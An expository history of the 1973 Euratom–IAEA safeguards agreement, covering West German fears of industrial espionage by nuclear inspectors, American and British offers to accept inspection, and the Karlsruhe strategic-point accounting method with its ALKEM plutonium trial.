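# The Euratom–IAEA safeguards agreement and West Germany's demands against industrial espionage

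## Nuclear safeguards in Western Europe and the treaty that changed them

The Euratom–IAEA safeguards agreement is a 1973 treaty that brought the civil nuclear industries of seven Western European states under international inspection. The parties listed in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement* (1973) are Belgium, Denmark, West Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and two organisations that each had their own inspectors, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Euratom had checked nuclear material in its member states since the late 1950s. The IAEA, based in Vienna, verifies compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

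West Germany bargained hard over the terms because its young nuclear industry hoped to export, and the industry's managers feared that foreign inspectors would take what they saw back to their own countries. Between 1967 and 1977 Bonn won rules that directed inspectors to nuclear material instead of whole plants, limited their access to agreed points, and had the IAEA check the work of Euratom's inspectors. A government that wanted to inspect a company developing advanced AI would face a similar difficulty, since its inspectors would have to see enough to answer the government's questions without taking trade secrets.

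### What a state could divert

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily. Most power reactors need fuel with around 3 per cent uranium-235, while bomb designers want something like 90 per cent. Enrichment plants raise the share, and the same machines can make both reactor fuel and bomb material if the operator runs the uranium through them more times for the latter. A plant that has brought uranium to 3 per cent has already done well over half the work of reaching 90.

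A fabrication plant then presses the enriched uranium into pellets and seals them in metal rods. The material passes through the plant as powder, pellets and scrap, and some of it sticks to the equipment. Because powder can't be counted, someone could take a little at a time and write it off as losses. Reactors are easier to watch, because the fuel sits in large bundles that an inspector can count and number. But in a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which works in a bomb without any enrichment. A large power reactor produces roughly 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the IAEA's later rule of thumb is that a state needs 8 kilograms for one bomb.

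That plutonium stays in the spent fuel, which is too radioactive to handle without heavy shielding. In a reprocessing plant, workers behind thick walls chop up the fuel, dissolve it in acid and chemically separate the plutonium for use in new fuel. Enrichment and reprocessing are therefore the two steps that worry governments most. Both spread despite secrecy. In its booklet *IAEA Safeguards*, the IAEA (1983) counted ten or more countries that had acquired enrichment technology, although the nuclear powers had kept it classified when they released most other nuclear knowledge in 1955. It said that probably twenty to twenty-five countries were technically capable of reprocessing.

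Safeguards are the accounting, measurement and inspection that governments use to detect whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. A plant's operator records what enters, what leaves and what remains, and inspectors audit these records and compare them with their own measurements. Inspectors cannot stop a diversion. Safeguards mainly provide evidence that a country is keeping its commitments, and the IAEA treated deterrence, through the risk of early detection, as a secondary purpose.

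The method suits nuclear material unusually well because most of it can be detected by its physical properties and measured accurately, unlike poison gas or bacteria. In the early years the material was also scarce, expensive and confined to a few countries, so governments could track it from the start.

### Two inspectorates

The IAEA began work in 1957 with powers that look broad on paper. Under Article XII of the Statute, inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose job involves the items under safeguards, as far as they need it to account for the material and to establish that it serves no military purpose. The host government may send its own officials along, provided they do not delay the inspector. The Agency may also examine the design of a plant, demand its operating records, approve the method of reprocessing and require a state to deposit surplus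 plutonium with the Agency. If the Board of Governors, the Agency's executive body, finds that a state has broken its undertakings, it must report this to all members and to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly. Staff must not disclose any industrial secret that they learn on duty, but West German industry would not consider this promise sufficient.

The IAEA could use its safeguards powers only on projects it had supplied itself or where governments asked for safeguards, so no state had to open its whole industry. The system also grew slowly. In 1961 the Board approved rules for small reactors, those producing up to 100 megawatts of heat, and the first inspection under them took place in 1962 at a research reactor in Norway. Rules for reactors of every size followed in 1965, for reprocessing plants in 1966 and for fabrication plants in 1968. When governments began to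 argue in 1967 about who should inspect the factories of Western Europe, the IAEA had been inspecting for five years but still had no agreed procedure for a fuel factory.

Euratom's inspectors had nearly the same right of entry as the IAEA's. In the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), they "shall at all times have access to all places and data", but only as far as their task requires, and national officials may accompany them if the state wishes. The IAEA Statute sets similar limits. Inside the plants, however, the two systems differed.

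Euratom dealt with companies directly. Anyone who set up a plant had to declare its basic technical characteristics to the Commission, Euratom's executive, which also recruited the inspectors. If a firm refused to admit them, the Commission could ask the president of the European Court of Justice for an order, and he had three days to decide. In urgent cases it could order the inspection first and seek his approval afterwards. Its penalties, from mildest to most severe, were a warning, the loss of financial or technical help, up to four months under an outside administrator, and the removal of the firm's nuclear material. The IAEA had no such powers over companies. It dealt with governments, and if one refused to cooperate, it could report the refusal, cut off its own assistance, ask for its supplies back and suspend the member.

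Euratom inspectors also checked for something different. IAEA inspectors had to establish whether material was serving a military purpose, while Euratom's had to establish whether it was still being put to the use its owner had declared, which did not have to be peaceful. The treaty forbade the Commission to discriminate according to what the material was for, and it exempted material being processed for defence needs. This suited France, which was building a bomb. For a West German power station, the two tests would nearly always give the same result. The difference still mattered a good deal to the Soviet Union, which had no seat in Euratom and no reason to trust it. The Soviet Union also cared that every Euratom inspector worked for a body that West Germany had helped to found.

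### What the United States conceded in 1958

The United States had a say in Western European safeguards because it supplied the uranium. From the mid-1950s it exported nuclear material and equipment under bilateral agreements, which usually gave Washington the right to examine designs, call for reports and send inspectors. In the 1960s it began to transfer these duties to the IAEA, but the Common Market countries had a different arrangement.

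Euratom and the United States signed the *Agreement for Cooperation* in Brussels on 8 November 1958. It set up a joint programme to build about a million kilowatts of nuclear power in Europe by the end of 1963. The United States offered a credit of up to 135 million dollars and up to 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235, contained in enriched uranium. Power-reactor fuel could contain up to 20 per cent uranium-235. The United States was prepared to sell uranium enriched to as much as 90 per cent for research and test reactors, as long as no reactor's fuel load held more than 8 kilograms of uranium-235.

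In return the Community guaranteed that nobody would use the supplies, or any material derived from them, for atomic weapons, for research on atomic weapons or for any other military purpose. This was a stricter condition than the one in Euratom's own treaty, and Euratom's inspectors had to apply it to American material. Article XII of the agreement made the Community solely responsible for safeguards. An annex set out how Euratom should run them, including design reviews, operating records, independent measurements and access at all times for its own inspectors. The Americans would help set up the system, consult frequently and take part in "exchanges of visits", so that each side could satisfy itself that the system worked. However, no article gave American officials the right to enter a European plant and measure what was there.

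The United States kept some leverage because the cooperation would continue only as long as Euratom maintained an effective safeguards system that followed the agreed principles. With reactors waiting for American fuel, the threat of ending cooperation was real, though blunt, but it did not help anyone outside the agreement.

Sterling Cole, the American who was the first head of the IAEA, strongly opposed the concession. He thought that it undercut the Agency's main task and that other regions would soon want the same privilege, with a "Latinatom" next. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted a united Western Europe more than a uniform system of inspection, and Cole lost. There was a decent case for their position, since inspectors drawn from six nations guard each nation against cheating by the others, and the French had good reason to watch the Germans.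 But in 1967 a Dutch advisory commission pointed out that the further the six states integrated, the more Euratom's safeguards would amount to self-inspection.

### What Article III asked, and of whom

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. Article III made the IAEA's safeguards, until then voluntary, compulsory for states without nuclear weapons that joined the treaty. Each had to conclude an agreement with the IAEA and accept safeguards "on all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" on its territory or under its control. Source material is, roughly, natural uranium and thorium, and special fissionable material is plutonium and enriched uranium. The treaty thus extended safeguards from the particular reactors or shipments a country had submitted to all its nuclear material in peaceful use, including uranium it had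 enriched itself in a plant of its own design.

The article also set limits that West Germany later relied on. The safeguards had the exclusive purpose of verifying that nobody diverted nuclear energy to weapons or other nuclear explosives, so inspectors had no grounds to collect other information. Governments had to apply them without hampering economic or technological development. States could conclude their agreements with the IAEA individually or together, so the Euratom countries could negotiate as a group. Parties could export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons only if the material came under safeguards, a condition that mattered to exporters nearly as much as the inspections at home.

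The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which meant the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Article III did not require these five to accept IAEA inspection. Euratom had six members when the negotiators settled the text, and the definition divided them. France, which had tested its first bomb in 1960, stayed out of both the negotiations and the treaty, and would not have had to admit IAEA inspectors even if it had signed. Under the treaty, Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany would have to admit them. Although the Community intended to have a single nuclear market, Euratom alone would inspect a fuel factory on the French bank of the Rhine, while both Euratom and the IAEA would inspect a competitor on the German bank.

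American negotiators had anticipated the difficulty. According to a history of the article by PNNL, an American government laboratory, their draft treaty of August 1965 referred to "International Atomic Energy Agency or equivalent international safeguards". The word "equivalent" would have let Euratom continue as before. The Soviet Union refused to let West Germany's partners vouch for its compliance, and the phrase was dropped during drafting.

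### West Germany's stake

West Germany started late in nuclear power but advanced quickly. Its first large power station, at Gundremmingen in Bavaria, used an American reactor design and started up in 1966 under the same joint programme that had left safeguards to Euratom. By then the large electrical firms Siemens and AEG were developing their own designs from American-licensed technology, and in 1968 Siemens won an order for a power reactor in Argentina. The research centre at Karlsruhe was working on the fast breeder, a reactor that makes more plutonium than it burns, and a pilot reprocessing plant was under construction next door. German engineers were also developing the gas centrifuge, a cheaper way to enrich uranium than the method the nuclear powers had first used. Bonn hoped to compete with American companies in selling complete plants abroad, but inspectors would need to examine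 much of the technology it hoped to sell.

The same list explains why other governments insisted on inspection. West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make atomic weapons on its territory, but its civil programme was giving it the means. According to a 1966 American intelligence estimate, as summarised by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the country could produce enough fissile material for a weapon within two years.

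Bonn was slow to accept the treaty. According to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*, Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger's coalition was split from the outset over whether to join and on what conditions, and it put off the decision until the 1969 election. Willy Brandt's new government signed within weeks of taking office, but ratification waited for a safeguards agreement acceptable to Bonn. The IAEA later dated the approval of its model agreement to before the end of 1970, which is slightly early, because the committee that drafted the text finished its work in March 1971.

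| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1967 | The United States drafts Article III and negotiates over it with its allies and the Soviet Union |
| November 1969 | West Germany signs the NPT |
| 1971 | The IAEA's Board approves the model agreement, its template for safeguards under the NPT |
| April 1973 | Euratom, the IAEA and seven states sign the safeguards agreement |
| February 1974 | The Bundestag, West Germany's parliament, votes on ratifying the NPT |
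| May 1975 | West Germany deposits its ratification |
| February 1977 | The safeguards agreement enters into force |

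## What West Germany feared inspectors would learn

At the start of January 1967, West German politicians were still discussing the Non-Proliferation Treaty almost entirely as a question of defence and of who in NATO would have a say over nuclear weapons, but within weeks they were talking about industry. On 31 January the United States sent the Euratom countries a draft of Article III that put all peaceful nuclear activity in states without nuclear weapons under IAEA safeguards. Willy Brandt, then foreign minister, told the Bundestag on 1 February that the treaty should widen the peaceful use of nuclear energy, not hamper it. A week later, in Washington, he discussed industrial espionage with the American secretaries of state and defence.

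Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty argued more vehemently in public. Werner Marx, a Christian Democratic member of parliament, told a newspaper that the Soviets could paralyse whole branches of industry on the pretext that West Germany was secretly arming. Fritz Berg, the president of the Federation of German Industries, warned that without changes the treaty would set the country back to the level of an agrarian state. Konrad Adenauer, the former chancellor, called it the Morgenthau Plan squared, after the American wartime proposal to strip Germany of its industry. The tabloid *Bild* wrote that the treaty would turn the owners of atomic weapons into industrial inspectors all over the world.

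Other countries shared this worry, though less vocally. According to the Wilson Center, British diplomats reported in 1967 that officials in Bonn, Brussels, The Hague, Luxembourg, Paris and Rome feared commercial espionage by inspectors representing the nuclear powers. *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, which the French chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt wrote while he chaired the IAEA's Board, names Japan and West Germany as the main countries that argued safeguards would expose them to spying.

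### What an inspector could carry away

The West German government's atomic programme of 1967 nearly doubled public spending on nuclear technology. Planners expected nuclear power to supply 35 to 40 per cent of the country's electricity by 1980, and one estimate put exports at more than 200 billion marks by 1990. These forecasts depended on German firms mastering fast breeders, reprocessing and enrichment, which they had developed only in pilot plants or laboratories. If their secrets leaked at that stage, the firms could lose their lead before they had sold anything.

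In all of these technologies an inspector can learn something valuable just by doing his job. Fuel for a fast breeder is a mixture of plutonium and uranium oxides, and a manufacturer spends years finding the right proportions and a reliable way to press and bake the pellets. An inspector has to know how much plutonium each batch contains, so he learns the proportions. He also sees how much material ends up as scrap, so he can judge how well the process works. At a reprocessing plant he compares the plutonium that enters in spent fuel with the plutonium that comes out, and the difference shows how efficient the chemistry is.

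Enrichment is the clearest example. Engineers measure an enrichment plant's output in separative work units, which count the effort spent on separating the isotopes. Making one kilogram of 3 per cent uranium from natural uranium takes about 3.8 units if the waste still contains 0.25 per cent uranium-235. A nuclear accountant needs to know the weight and enrichment of the feed, product and waste, and anyone with those figures can calculate the plant's total output. Suppose a plant makes 25 tonnes of 3 per cent uranium a year, which takes about 95,000 units. An inspector who also knows that the plant has 20,000 centrifuges can work out, without seeing any drawings, that each one does a little under 5 units a year. A competitor would pay for that figure.

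West Germans worried that inspections would reveal industrial secrets to both the Soviet bloc and their own allies. The IAEA had members on both sides of the Cold War, so a Soviet, Polish or Czechoslovak inspector might visit a plant in Karlsruhe or Hanau. The worry was reasonable, because Soviet intelligence services did use posts in international organisations as cover. Some critics also thought that Moscow would use inspections as a pretext to harass German research. American companies were the Germans' licensors and also their main rivals, and the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker wrote in 1967 about the wish to run a German plutonium industry without disclosing technical details to American competitors.

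West Germany had little influence over which inspectors the IAEA would send. In 1967 only 3 of the agency's 150 senior officials were West German. In Euratom, Bonn was the largest contributor, paying over a third of the budget, and every inspector came from a partner country. An IAEA inspector might also go home after a few years and work for his own government or a rival firm. The agency's secrecy rule would still formally bind him, but a company would struggle to prove that he had broken it. Patents would not help much either, since process know-how is often worth more kept secret than published in a patent.

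Inspections could disrupt plants and add expense even if no inspector spied. An exact stocktaking in a fuel factory or reprocessing plant can require operators to stop production and clean residues out of the lines. Nobody in 1967 knew how inspectors would keep track of the tonnes of plutonium that a breeder industry would need, and German officials expected interruptions and extra expense. If the IAEA inspected plants in addition to Euratom, operators would have to prepare for both. The European Commission also feared that companies would build in France to avoid the second set of inspectors, and that research might move there too.

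These complaints were the more solid part of the case, because a plant manager could estimate the costs involved. They were also easier to address, by limiting the number of inspections or having the two inspectorates share the work. The West German government's first idea was to use as few inspectors as possible and let automatic instruments do most of the measuring, an approach that scientists at Karlsruhe would soon work out in detail.

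### Doubts at home

The government's advisers were less sure than its politicians that inspections would do harm. Analysts at the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik, a research institute that advised the government on foreign policy, wrote in confidential papers in 1967 that IAEA inspections had so far satisfied the parties involved. They were unsure to what extent stricter safeguards would hinder peaceful work. They still advised against accepting IAEA inspection, mainly because East and West were likely to interpret the treaty differently and West Germany would suffer from the dispute. The IAEA's good record was also limited, because it had inspected mostly reactors and the secrets were mainly in the factories.

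The nuclear industry was reluctant to criticise the treaty in public. The German Atomic Forum, its main association, published its first critical comment on 27 February 1967, and only after Gerhard Stoltenberg, the research minister, had urgently asked for one. The trade journal *Atomwirtschaft* deplored the "hysteria" in the public debate and argued that West Germany should welcome any step that made the spread of nuclear weapons harder. This weakens the case that industry drove the campaign, but it does not show that managers were relaxed about inspectors. Their companies needed American uranium and wanted customers to treat reactors as ordinary goods, so they had good reason to avoid a public quarrel about nuclear weapons.

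The journalist Günther Gillessen, writing in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, and Karl Bechert, a physicist and Social Democratic member of parliament, were among the few who spoke up against the hostile coverage of the IAEA. Sebastian Haffner, a columnist for the magazine *Stern*, compared the orchestration of the press campaign to the methods of Joseph Goebbels. Kiesinger, the chancellor, thought the campaign had been too loud but said it had helped Bonn's bargaining position, and Stoltenberg later agreed. The fears may still have been sincere, but the intensity of the coverage is a poor measure of how deep they were.

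### Other reasons for resisting inspection

American officials suspected that Bonn was not giving its real reason. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), a background paper for the American delegation to Adenauer's funeral that April, traced all of Germany's problems with the treaty to one unspoken consideration: West Germany did not want to give up access to nuclear arms for ever without some progress on reunification, which the Soviet Union opposed. The London *Times* had made much the same argument in February, calling the industrial worries largely camouflage and pointing out that West Germany would be completely isolated if it gave its true motive. The American paper is evidence of what Washington believed, but its account of German motives was a guess.

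A desire for equal status is a simpler explanation of West Germany's demands. Goldschmidt wrote that West Germany, Japan and Italy had already had to accept one form of discrimination by giving up the bomb, and would accept international inspection only if they had exactly the same freedoms in civil nuclear energy as the nuclear powers. Bonn's demand that the IAEA also inspect civil plants in the United States and Britain fits this explanation better than the fear of spies, because inspections there would not protect West German secrets.

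European integration was also a concern, especially in Brussels. By 1967 Euratom had lost much of its purpose because France had stopped taking it seriously, and its inspectorate was one of the few parts that still worked well. The Commission feared that Euratom might not survive without the inspectorate and that the damage would spread to the rest of the European Communities. Commission officials also disliked a treaty that would split a common market into inspected and uninspected zones. In Bonn the argument had emotional appeal too, because many West German officials felt at home in NATO and the Communities but regarded the United Nations and its agencies as foreign.

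The political scientist Matthias Küntzel, who interviewed many of the negotiators in the late 1980s, argued that Bonn also defended Euratom's inspectors partly to keep open the possibility of a future European nuclear force. Euratom's rules allowed military use, while the IAEA would have obstructed any joint weapons project. He had some good evidence. A minister's notes record Adenauer telling the cabinet in October 1956 that Euratom would in time give West Germany a normal route to nuclear weapons. In 1957 and 1958 France, West Germany and Italy planned to build warheads together, until Charles de Gaulle ended the project. In March 1967 Walter Hallstein, the German president of the Common Market's Commission, told the European Parliament that the possible loss of a European nuclear defence was the main question raised by the treaty.

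This evidence shows that leading West Germans wanted to keep the option, but not that the option decided their position on inspection. Küntzel himself found no sign that France would overcome its distrust of a German role in firing nuclear weapons. The treaty's first two articles would also have banned a joint weapons project regardless of who did the inspecting, and Washington had already agreed that a fully united Europe could inherit the French or British arsenal. IAEA inspectors would therefore have mattered mainly if Bonn had meant to prepare for weapons in secret or to leave the treaty later.

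The Dutch had their own centrifuge programme and so had much the same secrets to lose, yet their government, which also opposed a European nuclear force, insisted on IAEA inspection. This suggests that fear of spies alone can't explain Bonn's resistance. But Japan had no European force to protect and still raised the same industrial objections. Most likely, several groups in Bonn resisted IAEA inspection for different reasons, and espionage was the argument they could all use in public.

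The state also wanted to protect secret research of its own, which the Defence Ministry paid for, into the effects of nuclear weapons, such as how to shield tanks from radiation. The official who coordinated this research objected to IAEA inspection of it as early as 1965. Küntzel found no direct evidence that the researchers were designing a weapon.

### Theft and spying since the 1970s

Nobody appears to have documented a case of an IAEA inspector stealing an industrial secret from a plant, but a theft could have gone unrecorded. An inspector could remember a figure and repeat it at home without leaving a trace, and a company that suspected him might prefer to keep quiet. West Germany also accepted inspections only after winning limits on them, including a right to refuse individual inspectors, so the lack of documented cases may mean that the limits worked, not that they were unnecessary.

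The best-known theft of European nuclear technology was by an insider, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who joined an Amsterdam engineering firm in 1972. The firm was a contractor for the Dutch partner in Urenco, the company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had set up to enrich uranium with centrifuges. In late 1974 Khan spent about two weeks at the plant in Almelo, where he helped translate German documents on a newer centrifuge into Dutch. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 and soon took charge of its enrichment programme. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court quashed the verdict because he had not properly received the summons. Khan denied having stolen anything, but Pakistan's early centrifuges closely followed Urenco designs. IAEA inspectors later found related machines in Iran and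 Libya, which had bought them through his network.

The secret that West Germany most wanted to keep got out through a trusted employee of a friendly country's contractor. German citizens also sold secrets. In 1999 a German court convicted Karl-Heinz Schaab, an engineer who had worked for another Urenco contractor, of selling centrifuge drawings to Iraq. Because both men worked for contractors, Bonn's rules for inspectors could not have stopped them.

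A case from Iraq comes closer to what the Germans had feared. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM borrowed most of its experts from governments and relied on their intelligence services for leads. When Iraq hid equipment and documents, UNSCOM began listening to Iraqi radio traffic with help from the United States, Britain and Israel. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who resigned in 1998, described this publicly.

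In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's monitoring equipment to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military for its own purposes. Officials in Washington confirmed that American intelligence had worked with the inspectors, but said the aim was to disarm Iraq. Richard Butler, the head of UNSCOM, denied that he had let any country use it for spying. The eavesdropping is not in dispute, but it remains unclear how much of the material served American ends and who at UNSCOM knew. At the end of 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body that employed its own staff. The secrets Iraq lost were military, not commercial, and UNSCOM's inspectors had far wider access than any that West Germany faced. Still, the case shows that a government can use an international inspectorate for its own ends, and that this is easier when governments lend the inspectors.

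Iran's 2025 accusations against the IAEA are much weaker. In June, Iranian state television announced that Iranian intelligence had brought thousands of documents out of Israel, some of them about nuclear sites. Iranian officials claimed the documents proved that the IAEA had passed confidential papers to Israel, and they blamed the Agency for the killing of Iranian nuclear scientists. They published an outline of the documents but no proof that an inspector had handed anything over. Israel also had other sources. Its agents took a large part of Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018, and a 2007 Security Council sanctions list named two of the scientists, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoon Abbasi.

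There is better evidence of a leak in the opposite direction, from the IAEA to Iran. In a report of 31 May 2025, the IAEA stated that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential documents belonging to the Agency. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, called this a bad sign for cooperation. He also said that the papers Iran claimed to have taken from Israel seemed to concern the country's Soreq research centre, which the IAEA inspects. If so, Iran obtained information about an inspected site, though not necessarily from the IAEA. An inspectorate that gathers secrets from many countries is a target for theft, a danger that the Germans discussed much less in 1967 than the risk of dishonest inspectors.

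### Opening American and British plants

The United States tried to meet the German and Japanese complaint by offering to accept inspections itself. On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson announced that the IAEA could inspect American nuclear plants, except those that bore directly on national security. Britain made a similar offer two days later. Both countries already had nuclear weapons, and the purpose of the offers was commercial. According to the American safeguards agreement with the IAEA, the American offer was meant to show other countries that inspection would not put them at a commercial disadvantage.

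Bonn also saw an indirect benefit in having inspectors work in American and British plants. Washington and London, which wrote the rules, would then have their own reasons to keep inspections cheap, brief and discreet, and this would help protect West German secrets.

The cost of the offers soon became a problem. According to *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, a history by the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, as many American and British plants qualified as there were plants in all the states without nuclear weapons combined. Inspecting them all would have required the IAEA to double its safeguards budget, with no gain in security. Australia led a group of countries that proposed a compromise in which the IAEA would fully inspect only American and British plants that were of advanced design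 or sensitive for international competition. West Germany, Japan and Italy supported the idea, which suggests that they cared more about which American plants the IAEA inspected than how many.

The American agreement entered into force in December 1980, more than three years after IAEA inspectors began work in West Germany. The United States then gave the IAEA a list of over 200 plants, and the Agency chose two power reactors and one fuel factory to inspect. Every two years or so it switched to a different set. It could also place plants under a lighter regime that required design information and accounts but not routine inspections. By 1985 inspectors were working at four of about 250 civil facilities in the United States.

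The offer had more effect than that figure suggests. The IAEA had focused on plants that competed with foreign ones, and by the end of 1984 it had at some point chosen every commercial factory in the United States that made fuel for power reactors, under either the full or the lighter regime. Between 1983 and 1985 its inspectors also visited a new centrifuge plant in Ohio, a potential competitor to Urenco, including the halls where the centrifuges stood. An American fuel manufacturer could therefore expect to show foreign inspectors its plant or at least its records. But full inspection of an American plant lasted about two years, while a West German competitor was inspected for as long as it handled nuclear material. The United States, unlike West Germany, could also take a plant off the list for reasons of national security.

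Goldschmidt thought the American and British offers were mostly a psychological gesture and compared the two governments to a traveller who may choose which suitcases customs officers open. He also noted that the Soviet Union refused to make a similar offer under any circumstances, though it signed a limited agreement in 1985. For West German industry, the more important absence was France, the neighbour to which its investment would supposedly move. France made no offer in 1967, and its own agreement with the IAEA took effect only in 1981. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation credits the American and British offers with helping to win over the main industrial countries, and the West German and Japanese governments publicly stressed their importance. The offers gave politicians in both countries an answer to the charge of discrimination, but did much less to equalize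 the daily burden of inspection.

The complaint came back in the 1990s. After inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden from them, the IAEA proposed to visit sites without declared nuclear material and to ask for reports on exports of related technology. According to Annette Schaper's *The Case for Universal Full-Scope Safeguards on Nuclear Material* (1998), Germany, Japan, Belgium, Switzerland and Spain objected that the first proposal left out the nuclear powers and would put their own industries at a disadvantage. The United States, Britain and France then agreed to some of the new measures, which Schaper thought largely answered the objection. Russia and China offered the least. American companies were by then complaining too, and Schaper expected their complaints to resemble those of German industry.

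## Measuring the flow of nuclear material at strategic points

In August 1967 scientists at the Karlsruhe research centre began to work out how inspectors could keep track of uranium and plutonium without seeing much of the plants that processed them. Their leader, the physicist Wolf Häfele, also ran the centre's fast breeder programme, so inspectors would eventually inspect his own projects. In *Safeguards System Studies and Fuel Cycle Analysis*, Häfele, Gmelin and colleagues (1968) argued that if all the nuclear material in civil use stays in civil use, nobody can make a weapon from it. Inspectors therefore have to follow the material but have no reason to study the machines that process it.

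The IAEA and Euratom had designed their inspections when there was little to inspect beyond single research reactors. Häfele's group expected competing commercial plants to handle vastly more material. It also wanted to end open-ended inspection, in which an inspector who had to make sure that nothing improper was going on could always ask to see another room. Under the Karlsruhe proposal, the inspector's work would be finished once the material accounts balanced to within a set percentage, at a set level of confidence. The group left both figures open.

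### Following the material through a plant

Inspectors using the method first divide the fuel cycle into areas, with boundaries where the material is easy to measure. The IAEA later did the same, and usually divides a reprocessing plant into three areas. The first runs from the spent fuel store to the tank that collects the dissolved fuel, the second covers the chemical separation, and the third is the store for the finished uranium and plutonium.

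The inspectors then choose strategic points, places where measurements, taken together, are enough for safeguards. The 1971 model agreement made "strategic point" a legal term. Häfele's group regarded the entrances and exits of each plant as the most important points. To find out where accuracy mattered most, it simulated reprocessing plants on a computer and added random errors to each measurement. The largest uncertainty arose at the tank of dissolved fuel, so better instruments would help most there. The tank is also the earliest place where anyone can measure the plutonium in spent fuel directly. Before the fuel reaches it, the inspectors have only an estimate from reactor calculations.

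The measurement method depends on the form of the material. Inspectors can weigh powders and solutions and send samples to a laboratory, but once the fuel is sealed in metal rods, they can't take a sample without destroying a rod. For plutonium, the Karlsruhe scientists used a calorimeter, which measures the heat that plutonium gives off as it decays. If inspectors know the mix of isotopes, they can calculate the amount of plutonium from the heat. Someone could replace the plutonium with another substance that gives off heat in the same way, so the group suggested counting neutrons as well.

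Between the strategic points, inspectors rely mainly on walls and other physical barriers, which they call containment. Operators already keep plutonium in shielded cells or glove boxes for safety, and if it can leave only through a measured exit, nobody has to look inside. Inspectors also seal containers and valves, and they watch the openings with cameras, radiation detectors or their own eyes, which is called surveillance. These measures are almost enough on their own at a power reactor, where the fuel bundles can be counted. Häfele's group proposed sealing the bundles, recording crane movements and monitoring radiation in the reactor hall.

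In other plants some material always remains in the tanks, pipes and machines. To measure it without opening the equipment, the group wanted operators to wash out the plant so that the residue would flow past a strategic point. They would do this once or twice a year, during their own scheduled clean-outs. The inspectors can then draw up a material balance, a comparison of what entered, left and remained in an area over a period. The gap in it is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

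MUF = opening inventory + inputs − outputs − closing inventory

Suppose a plant starts the half-year with 12 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200, ships out 197 as product and waste, and has 13 left at the end. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2 kilograms. MUF is almost never zero, because every measurement has some error, and it can be negative. The inspectors have to decide whether the 2 kilograms are due to ordinary error or theft.

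The group's rules on access followed from this scheme. Inspectors would go only to the strategic points and would not interfere with production. If experience showed that they needed to see somewhere else, the parties would agree to add a strategic point there. Inspectors would need to know a plant's design only as far as it affected the containment and the position of the points. Tamper-proof instruments connected to a computer would gradually replace the inspectors.

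### A trial with 42 missing grams

Häfele's group tried the method at ALKEM, a commercial plutonium fuel manufacturer on the Karlsruhe site that could handle about 200 kilograms of plutonium a year. The IAEA, Euratom, the American Atomic Energy Commission and the West German research ministry sent observers. The inspectors followed one production run of 186 fuel pins, which are thin rods filled with pellets of mixed uranium and plutonium oxide. They set up four strategic points: the plutonium store with its weighing box, the station for checking finished pellets, a calorimeter for finished pins and the room for analysing waste. At the group's request, the company secretly removed some plutonium during the run.

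The inspectors measured about 5,070 grams of plutonium going in. They found about 4,210 grams in the pellets, 678 in scrap and 134 in waste and residues, which left 48 grams missing. The combined error was typically about 8 grams (one standard deviation). Allowing for 1.65 standard deviations, or 13 grams, they could state with 95 per cent confidence that at least 35 grams were missing; ALKEM had actually taken 42 grams.

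This result was good but slightly lucky. The group calculated that the inspectors had only a 22 per cent chance of being able to claim a loss of as much as 35 grams, though they were almost certain to establish a loss of at least 10. The group also knew that there was something to find, whereas in an ordinary production run a shortfall of 48 grams might have been plutonium stuck in a machine.

The trial was more intrusive than the theory implied. Inspectors and their helpers spent about 900 working hours on 5 kilograms of plutonium. They had to enter the rooms where ALKEM made its pellets, accompany plutonium from the store to the scales, and supervise the plant's cleaning before and after the run. The accounts also showed ALKEM's scrap rate, about 13 per cent, the sort of figure manufacturers wanted to hide.

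Häfele and his colleagues blamed some of the intrusion on ALKEM's cramped building, where the calorimeter had to stand in a room meant for something else. They designed a hypothetical fuel factory in which plutonium could enter and leave only at guarded points and staff passed through a single monitored lock. They concluded that a modern safeguards system was achievable in the short term.

### A plan for a reprocessing plant

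In April 1970 the Karlsruhe scientists published a much more detailed safeguards plan for the neighbouring pilot reprocessing plant (WAK), *Development of Safeguards Procedures for a Reprocessing Plant* (Hagen, Nentwich et al., 1970). The IAEA had commissioned the work, so it was more than a West German bargaining paper. The scientists assumed a plant that would process 40 tonnes of uranium oxide fuel a year. WAK had not yet started up, and they expected its operation to test some of their assumptions.

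The plan had three strategic areas: the spent fuel store, an inspection room with a place in the laboratory, and the stores for products and waste. It depended on the inspection room, which did not exist yet. There, inspectors would read instruments connected to the operator's own measuring system. They would not enter the row of 14 concrete cells where the chemical separation took place.

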